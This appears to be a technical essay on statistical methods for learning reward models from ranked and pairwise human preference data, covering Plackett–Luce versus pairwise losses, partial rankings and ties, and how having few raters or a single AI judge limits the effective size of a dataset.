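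Most of the lost information concerns poor responses. Suppose eight of nine responses have equal rewards and the developer wants to estimate how far the ninth is from them. If the ninth response's reward is 2 higher, the split keeps 99% of the information. If it is 2 lower, the split keeps only 70%. A strong response tends to be chosen early, so Plackett–Luce has little to add. A poor one remains until the end, and the split ignores the high correlation among its repeated losses to other responses. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses therefore gains almost nothing from Plackett–Luce on the responses that matter most.

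If people's preferences are the same on every prompt, Plackett–Luce also removes the need to choose weights for rankings of different lengths. Adding up the losses gives each ranking the right influence, because the curvature of its loss already reflects how much information it contains. If preferences vary between prompts, long rankings still get too much weight, and the ordinary error bars are again too narrow.

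### What theory and experiments found

Zhu and colleagues prove that the Plackett–Luce loss and the loss that splits each ranking into pairs both lead to the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. They also show that the Plackett–Luce estimates have lower variance in large datasets, because only the Plackett–Luce loss uses the full likelihood of each ranking.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for finite datasets favor the split instead. The upper bound on the error has an extra factor of K² for Plackett–Luce, which is 81 for rankings of nine, but not for the split. They think this factor comes from a loose analysis of Plackett–Luce, which is very likely right, since the information in a ranking grows with K under either loss.

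Their simulations agree with the large-sample theory. They drew the features and the true parameters at random from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both estimates approached the true parameters as the number of rankings grew. Plackett–Luce had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four, as expected from the table above.

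A later result shows the benefit of longer rankings directly. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study a learner that chooses which responses to show the rater in each round. They measure the learner's shortfall, meaning how much lower the true reward is for the response it picks than for the best one available. After T rounds with K responses each and d features, the main term in their limit on the shortfall is proportional to

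d / √(K × T).

Doubling the length of the rankings therefore helps as much as doubling their number, in line with the factor of k that Negahban and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues prove the same main term for both losses. They also prove that no method can get below a multiple of d / (K√T), which leaves a gap of √K between what they achieved and this lower bound.

In the paper's experiments, splitting each ranking into pairs worked better than treating it as one observation with Plackett–Luce. With five features, 100 candidate responses and rankings of five, the shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.02 for the pairwise version and 0.04 for Plackett–Luce. With rankings of ten, the 200 rounds took 1.31 seconds for the pairwise version and 6.89 seconds for Plackett–Luce.

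These results are weak evidence about which loss is better for an existing dataset. The Plackett–Luce version has to average over the rankings that the rater might give to choose the responses for each round, while the split's selection rule needs no such average. Lee and colleagues approximated the average with five random rankings, and they attribute both the slower speed and the worse result to this approximation. When they chose the responses at random instead, the shortfalls were almost the same, at 0.07 for the split and 0.08 for Plackett–Luce. That gap is probably chance, because two runs of a method that always compares just two responses also differed by 0.01, even though the losses are identical in that case.

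Both groups generated their rankings from the Plackett–Luce model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) comes closer to practice, using rankings from an AI judge to train a simulated robot arm on three tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked pictures of the arm's attempts by how much progress they showed. A reward model learned from the rankings using one of the two losses, and the arm learned from the reward model. Each run used up to 728 rankings of three, four or five pictures. The table gives the percentage of final test episodes in which the arm completed the task, averaged over five runs.

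| Pictures per ranking | Loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| 3 | Pairwise split | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| 4 | Pairwise split | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 5 | Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| 5 | Pairwise split | 89 | 47 | 7 |

Plackett–Luce had the higher average in three of the nine matched cases, and the split had the higher average in the other six. The largest difference favored Plackett–Luce, 26% to 7% on pressing the button, with a p-value of 0.045 before correcting for multiple tests and 0.405 after. Katkuri and colleagues treat this difference as a hint that Plackett–Luce helps with longer rankings. The evidence is weak because the split did better with rankings of five on the drawer task, and no difference was significant after the correction.

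The experiment was also too small to detect the gain that theory predicts. For rankings of five, Plackett–Luce should reduce the standard errors of the rewards by about 4%, whereas the standard errors of the success rates were as large as 22 percentage points. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with a quarter as many rankings, one pair of matched runs ended with success rates of 15% for Plackett–Luce and 100% for the split, and another pair ended with 85% for Plackett–Luce and 0% for the split. Any effect of the choice of loss on final performance here is much smaller than the effect of the random seed.

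### When splitting gives the wrong rewards

In the cases so far, splitting each ranking into pairs has estimated the right quantity but given the wrong error bars. When the developer has, or keeps, only part of each ranking, the split may no longer estimate the right quantity.

Keeping just the best and worst responses is a tempting way to get one clear comparison per prompt. Suppose three responses have exp(reward) values of 2, 1 and 1, so that A should beat B with odds of 2 to 1. The pair A and B enters the dataset only when one of them comes first and the other last:

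- A comes first and B last with probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- B comes first and A last with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

The odds in the dataset are 3 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 1.10 between A and B instead of 0.69. The exaggeration grows with the length of the ranking. If A has a value of 2 and all the other responses have a value of 1, the odds for a ranking of K responses are exactly K to 1, or 9 to 1 with nine responses. The order of the rewards is still right in this example, but the predicted probabilities are much too close to 0 and 1.

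Raters may also give only a partial ranking in the first place. Khetan and Oh use an example with six items, in which the data show that

- a beats b and d,
- b beats c,
- c and d both beat e,
- e beats f.

Together these results imply 13 pairs. Fitting all 13 as independent comparisons gives rewards that stay wrong even with unlimited data, because it breaks the rule that an item paired with one lower item must be paired with every item below it. Item b, for example, is paired with c, e and f, but its order relative to d is unknown. Only a, e and f have a known order relative to every other item, and f has nothing below it. A consistent split therefore keeps a's five wins and e's win over f and discards the other seven pairs.

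Splitting a partial ranking into pairs works well when the rater picks only a single winner. If the developer pairs the winner with every loser, the rule holds, and the split loses no information compared with Plackett–Luce when the responses are equally good. However, a single choice among K responses carries only as much information as 2(K−1)/K independent comparisons, which is 1.5 for four responses and always less than 2. The 699,957 rows that Community Alignment's choices would produce therefore carry about as much information as 350,000 independent comparisons, before allowing for noise that several choices share.

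Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, reach the same conclusion for a learner that chooses its questions. Showing raters more than two items does essentially nothing to reduce the number of questions when they name only the winner, but the number falls by a factor of m when they rank their top m items. For nine equally good responses, ranking the top three is worth 5.2 comparisons, and the full ranking is worth 12.3. To use the Plackett–Luce loss on a top-three ranking, the developer only has to stop the sum after the third choice.

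### Adding up the compatible rankings

For other partial rankings, the full likelihood is the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with what the rater said. If the developer knows only the best and worst of nine responses, this means adding the probabilities of the 5,040 complete rankings that order the other seven differently. With this likelihood, even best-and-worst data lead to the right rewards if the model holds and the developer decided in advance which places to record.

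*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this likelihood to train language models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests for a computer program. One program ranks above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose there are three tests, and program 1 passes the first two, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 ranks above program 3, but program 2 isn't ranked against either. Three complete rankings agree with this, and their probabilities add up to σ(score of program 1 − score of program 3), which correctly leaves out program 2's score.

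Listing every ranking consistent with the known comparisons would be slow, so the algorithm works with subsets of the responses. For each subset, it takes each response that could be picked next without contradicting a known comparison, and multiplies the probability of that pick by the probability that the rest follow in a permitted order. Eight responses have 40,320 orders but only 256 subsets. In the coding experiments, the algorithm added less than 0.1% to the training time.

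The ranking likelihood did better than a pairwise loss on the same comparisons, but the margin varied widely. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 44.7% with the ranking likelihood and 39.7% with the pairwise loss. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67.9% and 66.3%. On IFM5, which tests whether a response follows several instructions at once, they were 61.3% and 61.0%. All figures are averages over three training runs.

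The results are encouraging for partial rankings, but they don't show that the likelihood helps by accounting for shared noise. The checks are automatic, so no rater's impression affects several pairs. Yamashita and colleagues also trained the language model directly instead of training a separate reward model, using the change in its probability for a response as the score. The benefit may come from how the losses distribute the gradient among responses. If all scores are equal and the developer sums the pairwise losses, the gradient on a program's score is seven times as large when it beats seven others as when it beats one. Under the ranking likelihood, it is only 1.75 times as large if the order of the seven losers is unknown.

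### When raters do not follow the model

Plackett–Luce makes stronger assumptions than splitting a ranking into pairs. With complete rankings, splitting recovers the correct rewards whenever each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, regardless of how the pairs depend on one another. Plackett–Luce requires its model to give the correct probability for the whole order.

Some raters may build a ranking by removing the worst response first and working upwards, instead of starting from the best. If they remove each response with probability proportional to exp(−reward), every pair still has its Bradley–Terry probability, so splitting the ranking into pairs still recovers the right rewards. Fitting Plackett–Luce does not, because last place is harder to reach by chance under that model than it is with these raters. With nine responses, it would estimate a response whose reward is 1 below the other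 eight as only 0.73 below them, and one whose reward is 1 above them as only 0.87 above.

Plackett–Luce implies that the relative chances of picking two items do not depend on which other items are available, a property Saha and Gopalan call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Near-duplicate responses can violate it. Suppose A and B are equally good and B′ is B with a few words changed. A rater who slightly prefers A will rank it first, and one who slightly prefers B will rank both B and B′ above A. A therefore comes first half the time and last half the time, whereas under Plackett–Luce with equal scores it would take each place a third of the time.

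Each response in a pair still wins half the time, so splitting the ranking into pairs gives all three responses equal rewards. Plackett–Luce puts A 0.25 below the copies, because last place lowers a reward more than first place raises it. If the raters record only the winner, A wins half the time and each copy a quarter, so both losses overrate A, putting it 0.69 above the copies. Responses sampled from a single language model are often similar, so developers should remove near-copies before asking for rankings, especially if raters record only the winner.

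Neither loss allows for ties. Suppose a rater calls a tie whenever the perceived values of two responses are within 1 of each other, and A's true lead over B is 1. The rater prefers A 50% of the time, prefers B 12% of the time and calls a tie 38% of the time. If the developer drops the ties, as the InstructGPT team did, A wins 81% of the remaining comparisons and its lead appears to be 1.43. If the rater has to choose and tosses a coin instead of calling a tie, A wins 69% of the comparisons and its lead appears to be 0.80.

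Adding up compatible rankings does not solve this, because it treats the order of a tied pair as unknown. With two responses, that is the same as dropping the tie. But a tie is evidence that the rewards are close, and a loss can use it by giving ties their own probability, with an extra parameter for how close two responses must seem to count as tied. The same problem limits Khetan and Oh's guarantee, which assumes that the developer chose the comparisons in advance and so does not cover raters who skip the ones they find difficult.

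A developer can check some of these assumptions by fitting the same rankings with both losses. If Plackett–Luce holds, the two sets of rewards should differ only by sampling error. A larger difference means the raters do not rank as the model assumes. The developer can also fit Plackett–Luce to the raters' first choices alone and then to their complete rankings. If the gaps between rewards are consistently smaller in the second fit, raters may be less careful about the lower places, and the developer can stop the sum after the first few choices.

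### Which loss to use

For complete human rankings of four to nine responses, the pairwise split is a sensible default if the developer batches by prompt and corrects the error bars. It loses 6% to 12% of the information when the responses are equally good, and less than that for the best responses when quality varies. It still works when raters rank from worst to best or see near-copies. Both the pairwise split and Plackett–Luce let the developer combine rankings with ordinary comparisons, because they treat a single pair in the same way.

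The case for Plackett–Luce is stronger when rankings are long or vary in length, or when the rewards of poor responses matter, as they do in reinforcement learning, where the language model has to learn what to avoid. For partial rankings that break Khetan and Oh's rule, a likelihood for the whole observation is better because splitting them into comparisons gets the rewards wrong. If raters seem reliable only about their favourites, the developer can ask for the top three and fit just those choices.

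Plackett–Luce accounts only for dependence within a ranking. The loss for a dataset is the sum of the losses for each ranking, which treats the rankings as independent. If one contractor who likes long answers ranks the responses to 830 prompts, the loss treats those rankings as 830 independent observations of what people prefer, even though the contractor's taste affects all of them.

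## When a few raters supply most of the comparisons

Collecting more labels from one contractor measures that person's tastes more precisely, but it doesn't show what other people like. When a few dozen people supply a whole dataset, the precision of the reward model can depend far more on the number of raters than on the number of labels.

### Why more labels stop helping

Suppose every comparison pairs a longer response with a shorter one that is equally good in other respects. The length feature is +1 if the longer response comes first and −1 if it comes second. Rater r gives length a weight wᵣ, and so chooses the longer response with probability σ(wᵣ). The weights have standard deviation τ across raters, and the developer wants to know their average.

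If choices are nearly even, a single comparison again has variance 4, so m comparisons measure one rater's weight with variance 4/m. Averaging over R raters reduces this to 4/(Rm). But even if the developer knew all R weights exactly, their average would differ from the average in the wider population, with variance τ²/R. Adding the two parts gives

variance ≈ τ²/R + 4/(Rm).

More labels per rater shrink only the second part.

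Suppose R = 40 raters make m = 1,000 comparisons each, and τ = 0.5, a value that is assumed rather than measured. If the average rater is indifferent to length, a rater one standard deviation above average then chooses the longer response 62% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below chooses it 38% of the time. The two parts of the variance are 0.00625 and 0.0001. The naive standard error, which leaves out the first part, is 0.01, while the true one is about 0.08. The 40,000 labels are therefore equivalent to 4/0.00635, or about 630, independent ones.

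The same 40,000 labels would be worth much more if they came from more people:

| Raters | Labels per rater | Standard error | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.080 | 630 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.027 | 5,500 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.013 | 25,000 |

With this τ, no rater can contribute the equivalent of more than 4/τ² = 16 independent comparisons, however many they label. The first 16 labels supply half of that limit, and the first 100 supply 86%.

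When raters do unequal amounts of work, the sum of their squared shares of the labels replaces 1/R. Suppose 20 people supply 80% of a dataset in equal parts and 95 others split the rest equally, which is roughly the pattern in the early helpful-harmless data. The squared shares then add up to 0.032, so the dataset of 115 raters is about as precise as one with 31 raters who each did the same amount of work.

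This applies only to features on which raters differ. If everyone dislikes arithmetic errors equally, τ is zero for that feature and all 40,000 labels count in full. A dataset's effective size therefore depends on the feature, and the same dataset can be large enough to estimate how much accuracy matters but far too small to estimate how much length matters.

### Correlation within a rater

Survey statisticians usually write the same result as a design effect,

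1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two labels by the same rater. Near even choices, a rater's probability of choosing the longer response changes by about 1/4 for each unit of weight, so these probabilities have variance τ²/16 across raters. A single label has variance 1/4. Dividing gives ρ ≈ τ²/4, or 0.0625 in the example, and a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.0625, or about 63.

This correlation is easy to overlook, since two labels by the same rater would agree on length 53% of the time instead of 50%. It matters only because each label is correlated with 999 others by that rater.

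Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to groups of raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions. They assume one label per rater. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 for illustration, because the correlation among such raters "has not been directly measured". Their ρ is the correlation between different people who share working conditions, while the ρ above is the correlation between one person's labels, and a dataset can have both.

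Small differences between vendors can matter a great deal because there are so few vendors. Suppose the 40 raters come from two vendors in equal numbers, and vendors' average weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.1. This adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the variance, nearly as much as the raters' individual tastes add, and hiring more people from the same two vendors would not reduce it.

A developer who knows which rater made each label can fit a separate weight for each rater and estimate τ from the variance of these weights, after subtracting the 4/m that comes from label noise. With 40 raters and many labels each, the estimate has a standard error of about 11%, which is accurate enough to show whether the naive error bars are off by a factor of eight.

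### Whose average the reward should represent

The term τ²/R counts as error only if the developer wants to estimate the preferences of people outside the dataset. If the target is the average preference of these 40 raters, differences among the raters add no error, because all 40 are in the sample. The variance is then 4/(Rm), and the naive standard error of 0.01 is correct.

A company might reasonably choose the narrower target, for example if the raters are its own trained reviewers and it wants the model to reproduce their judgements. The target can also be somewhere in between. If the 40 raters are a random half of a panel of 80, and only the panel matters, the between-rater part of the variance halves and the standard error is 0.057.

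*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the preferences it used as those of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than human values more broadly. The InstructGPT team kept the group small so that it could communicate closely with contractors who did the task full-time. This helps because clear instructions reduce misreadings of the task. But the published model went to users far outside the group, and for them the relevant target is the broader set of human values.

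The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population. InstructGPT's raters were not, because they had to pass a screening test that partly measured how well they identified potentially harmful text. If people who pass such a test prefer more cautious answers than users do, the average will be biased toward caution. Hiring more of them would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

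### Why pooling moves predictions toward 1/2

An ordinary reward model isn't given the raters' identities, so it learns the average of their choice probabilities. Suppose half of the raters see a reward gap of 3 in favour of response A and the other half see a gap of 1 in favour of B. The average gap is 1 in favour of A, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that A wins. But the first group chooses A with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.27, so A wins 61% of the time. To predict 0.61, the reward model has to set the gap at 0.45 instead of 1.

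This happens because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. If raters' gaps on a pair have a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s, pooling multiplies the average gap by roughly 1/√(1 + 0.35s²). The factor is 0.96 when s = 0.5, which hardly matters, but it falls to 0.65 when s = 2.

Differences between raters can make a reward model's error bars too narrow while pulling its predicted probabilities toward 0.5. Memorization pushes those probabilities toward 0 and 1, so the two effects may partly cancel in a calibration test and make both harder to detect.

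Whether the pull toward 1/2 is a fault depends on what the prediction is meant to measure. A prediction of 0.61 is right for a rater drawn at random, but misleading as a measure of how strongly a typical rater feels. The reward model can't distinguish a pair that splits people into two camps with strong preferences from a pair that leaves everyone indifferent. Fang and colleagues make this point about the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent disagreement only as a smaller reward gap. Their alternative gives each response a mean and a variance. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every choice probability unchanged. The method therefore also needs labels that place each response above or below two fixed levels of quality. The method can separate disagreement from indifference, but it doesn't use rater identities and so can't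 correct for having only 40 raters.

Pooling can reverse the order of two responses. If 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 4, B has the higher average reward, but A wins 54% of the comparisons. The pooled model ranks A first, much as a vote would. Describing the reward as an average of what people want can therefore mislead, because strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones.

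### Tests on raters absent from training

The InstructGPT team hired a second set of labelers who produced none of the training data. They came from the same vendors but took no screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training labelers.

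These figures measure how often labelers within each group agree with one another. They aren't evidence that the reward model works even better for new people, because they don't measure any model's accuracy or the agreement between the groups. Labelers in each group can agree among themselves even if the two groups prefer different responses.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives an example of such a mismatch. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Part of the difference could come from careless labeling instead of different tastes. Either way, the researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it, since training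 rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

The InstructGPT team ran a better test. They split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and measured accuracy on the fifth, repeating this five times with three random seeds each time. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on the held-out group and 72.4 ± 0.4% on labelers in the training groups. The drop of 2.8 points shows that most of what the models learned carries over to other labelers from the same pool.

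The small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the raters had similar tastes, because a pooled model learns only the average taste and so fits the raters in its training data almost as badly as it fits new ones. If the average comes from R raters, the squared distance between it and one rater's own weight is typically τ²(1 − 1/R) for a rater in the training data and τ²(1 + 1/R) for a new one. With 32 training raters, about four-fifths of the team, the two squared distances differ by only 6% whether τ is large or small, so a small drop is expected even if raters disagree a lot. The 2.8-point drop may even be larger than differences over one or two features could produce. The raters may have differed on many features at once, or the prompts may have contained clues to who labeled them.

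The held-out group also had the same vendors, instructions and chat room as the training groups. A test of this kind can't detect a preference that all the raters picked up from the instructions. To measure how well a reward model predicts users' preferences, the developer needs labels from users.

The separately hired labelers also compared the finished models, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that the improvement did not just reflect the tastes of 40 people. However, InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that raters with quite different tastes would probably agree on it, whereas close choices between two good responses depend more on taste.

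### Evidence from datasets that identify raters

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to test how much a model gains from information about who is judging. They trained one language model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned a set of numbers for each rater. Two years after the original study, 530 of its raters talked to both models, an untuned model and a model whose prompt described the rater, without knowing which was which.

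Raters preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but the personalized model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one. This could mean that tastes differ little, at least in the kinds of conversation people had in the study.

The small amount of data per person is another plausible explanation. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so the estimate of that rater's weight on a feature like length has a sampling variance of 4/19 = 0.21. If τ were 0.5, the true variance between raters would be 0.25, and only 54% of the variation in the estimated weights would reflect real differences in taste. Preferences may also have changed over two years. The result therefore suggests that individual tastes are hard to learn from 19 comparisons, but it is only weak evidence that those tastes are alike.

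Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of raters affects the labels by removing the least consistent raters from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on whether the content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

If inconsistent raters only added random noise, removing them would leave the averages almost unchanged. The large shift suggests that these raters are biased in a particular direction, so collecting more of their labels would not remove the bias. But part of the shift may come from how people use the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to one end tends to look consistent because their scores can't vary much. A habit of scoring high or low cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so the effect could be much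 smaller in comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency does not guarantee validity. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. An estimate of τ would include this as a difference in taste. The developer could remove the difference in interpretation with clearer instructions, whereas a genuine difference in taste calls for more raters.

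### Raters who change together

The formula for τ treats a rater's taste as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that it may shift with working conditions. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for instance after many prompts about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation.

In their model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a changed state, which moves the probability of one choice by δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the overall probability rises by 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12. This shift is the same whether or not the raters' states are correlated. Correlation makes the shift harder to measure because it leaves fewer independent observations, but collecting more data under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

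The proposal is plausible but still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take their public evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence from preference ranking. They suggest looking for preferences that drift within a session, or that change for many raters at once after new guidelines. A different mix of prompts or a new language model might also cause such changes, so the analysis has to account for both. Testing the central prediction, that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records of what each rater has seen, which outsiders do not have.

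### Random effects for raters

The statistical remedy is to put raters' tastes into the model. Each rater gets a personal deviation uᵣ from the average weights, and the model treats these deviations as draws from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates. The likelihood of one rater's labels is then

∫ [product of that rater's label probabilities, given u] × [density of u] du.

The labels are independent given u, but not after averaging over it, because the likelihood multiplies the label probabilities before integrating over u. If a rater repeatedly chooses long answers, those choices are now evidence mainly about that rater and only secondarily about the average. The model also estimates the average of the raters' own weights, so pooling no longer pulls the estimate toward zero.

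Cattelan fitted such a model to the Vienna survey of universities, in which each student faced all 15 pairs, though 91 of them overlooked one. When Cattelan treated the answers as independent, the standard errors of the universities' average appeal were 0.040 to 0.043. With personal effects, they were 0.073 to 0.087. The two models measure appeal on different scales, so it is fairer to compare each estimate with its own standard error:

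| University (relative to Stockholm) | Estimate ÷ standard error, independent | Estimate ÷ standard error, personal effects |
|---|---|---|
| London | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| Paris | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Barcelona | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| St. Gallen | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Milan | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Relative to the estimates, the errors are 1.4 to 1.8 times as large, for design effects of about 2 to 3. A ranking of six equally good items would have a design effect of (6 + 1)/3 = 2.3, so one student's answers seem to contain about as much information as a ranking. The comparison is rough because the second model also has to estimate how tastes vary.

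The correction can change a conclusion. If the comparisons are treated as independent, St. Gallen beats Milan by 1.98 standard errors, which Cattelan reports as significant with a p-value of 0.02. If that standard error grew by the same factor as the others, the difference would fall to between 1.1 and 1.4 standard errors, which would not be significant.

The Vienna design effects are modest because each student made only 15 comparisons. The same kind of dependence could produce much larger design effects when a contractor makes thousands.

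Random effects have limits that matter more for reward models than for comparisons of universities. Comparisons measure only differences in appeal, so they don't fully determine the correlations between tastes. Cattelan gives two solutions that fit the students' answers equally well, with a correlation between liking London and liking Paris of 0.05 in one and −0.07 in the other.

The full likelihood is also hard to compute. Even with six universities, it requires a five-dimensional integral for each of the 303 students, so Cattelan used an approximation based on pairs of answers. In simulations with 100 judges and four items, the approximate 95% intervals contained the true average appeal 93% to 96% of the time. In a more flexible model, they contained the true variances and covariances of tastes 91% to 94% of the time.

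To fit a random-effects reward model, the developer has to choose a few features on which raters' tastes may differ, or use the features in the network's last layer and hold the rest of the network fixed. The model then corrects only for differences in taste on those features. It also can't make up for having few raters. With 40 contractors, even an excellent random-effects model will give a standard error of about 0.08 for the weight on length, where an ordinary model gives 0.01. The estimate is no more precise, but the larger standard error shows the developer how uncertain it is.

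### A separate reward for each rater

A network can learn a reward for each rater instead of estimating only the spread of tastes. The usual design has a shared network that extracts features and a small output layer, or head, for each rater. Averaging the heads gives a reward for the group that weights every rater equally and avoids the shrinkage from pooling.

Each head learns mainly from one person's labels. With τ = 0.5, the best estimate of a rater's deviation from the average is the raw estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + 4/m). This factor is 0.98 for a contractor with 1,000 labels but only 0.54 for a PRISM rater with 19. Without such shrinkage, heads would mostly fit noise in small samples.

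Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by building each rater's numbers as a mixture of components that all raters share. They also trained the model on each comparison twice, once as the identified rater's choice and once as a generic user's, so that it had a default for people not in the training data. Their system adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, but the same design would work for reward heads.

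For a new user, though, a model with 40 heads provides no better information about the wider population than a pooled model does. Separate rewards are useful mainly when the people who supply the labels will also use the system, or when a new user can answer enough comparisons to show which raters they resemble.

### Caps, weights and assignments

A simpler remedy is to limit how many labels each rater contributes. If 20 of 100 raters supply 1,600 labels each and the other 80 supply 100 each, the developer can pool all 40,000 labels, keep at most 100 per rater, or keep them all but give each rater the same total weight.

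| Method | Labels kept | Standard error if τ = 0.5 | Standard error if raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 40,000 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Cap at 100 per rater | 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| Equal weight per rater | 40,000 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

The cap discards three-quarters of the data. This reduces the error by 40% for a feature on which raters differ, because it stops 20 people from dominating the average, but it doubles the error for a feature on which raters agree. Equal weighting does slightly better than the cap for both features, so there is little reason to discard labels that have already been collected. A random-effects model would reduce the errors further, to about 0.053 where raters differ and 0.010 where they agree, because it can weight raters differently for each feature.

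Caps make more sense before collection, when the money saved on one rater's labels can pay for labels from other people. Hiring more raters means more recruitment and training, and less of the close contact that the InstructGPT team valued. With τ = 0.5, replacing 40 raters who make 1,000 comparisons each with 400 who make 100 each would cut the standard error by two-thirds. Only a large drop in label quality would cancel that gain.

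Privacy researchers already use equal weighting. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) average the gradient over each user's comparisons before combining users, so that no one person can influence the model much. They assume that all users share one true reward, so their error bound keeps falling as each user supplies more labels. If users' tastes differed, τ²/R would remain however many labels each user supplied. They gave every user the same number of labels in their experiments, so they didn't test what equal weighting does when a few people supply most of the data.

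The method also drops raters whose gradients are far from those of most others. This lets it add less noise for the same privacy, but it may also drop raters with unusual tastes, which makes the data more uniform by excluding part of the population. Filtering raters for quality carries the same risk and may not improve the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out workers who agreed less with the researchers, their reward model did not improve.

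Developers should also decide which rater sees which prompt. Suppose 2,000 of the comparisons concern medical questions. The standard error for the weight on length in medical answers is 0.36 if two contractors label all of them, but 0.09 if all 40 contractors label 50 each. With only two contractors, the reward model may learn their tastes as if they were what people in general want from medical advice, and no later analysis can separate those tastes from general preferences.

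Splitting a prompt's comparisons among several raters has a similar benefit, since one person's reading of the prompt no longer affects every comparison. If the raters and their workloads stay the same, τ²/R for the whole dataset doesn't change. Splitting also means either giving up complete rankings by one person, which are quick to collect, or paying several people to read the same responses.

Collecting several votes on the same pair adds less information than the same number of independent votes would. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. A correlation of nearly 0.2 between the labelers' errors could explain the shortfall, and would make three votes equivalent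 to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation probably came from the researchers, because a researcher's careless choice made all three labelers appear wrong together.

### An AI judge is one rater

If a single AI judge labels every comparison, R = 1 and the variance formula becomes τ² + 4/m. With τ = 0.5, a million labels then provide no more evidence about the wider population than 16 independent ones. They can still measure the judge's own preferences extremely well. A developer who wants a smaller, cheaper copy of the judge only needs to estimate those preferences, and so doesn't have to adjust the naive error bars for the use of a single judge.

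For any other target, even the formula gives overly optimistic results, because it assumes the judge is a random draw from the people whose preferences matter. A language model may prefer its own style, or longer responses, more than almost any person would. Its difference from the average person is then a fixed bias of unknown size, which only human labels on some of the same comparisons can reveal. Calling the judge again on the same pair averages out chance variation between its answers but doesn't remove the bias.

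Asking one model to play many people does not produce many raters either. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o imitating each of the 530 participants, based on the participant's profile. The simulated raters ranked the four language models in roughly the same order as the humans. But they were far more alike than the humans, had a stronger position bias, and predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to compare models overall, but their spread would greatly underestimate τ.

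Using several different models as judges does help, by an amount that depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If J judges are equally accurate and each pair of judges has error correlation c, the panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)c)

independent judges. However many judges the developer adds, this never exceeds 1/c.

| Error correlation (c) | 3 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
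| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If c is 0.5, a third judge is still worth considering, but the fourth to tenth together add only 0.3 of a judge. A judge that makes different mistakes would be a better addition, even if it is slightly less accurate.

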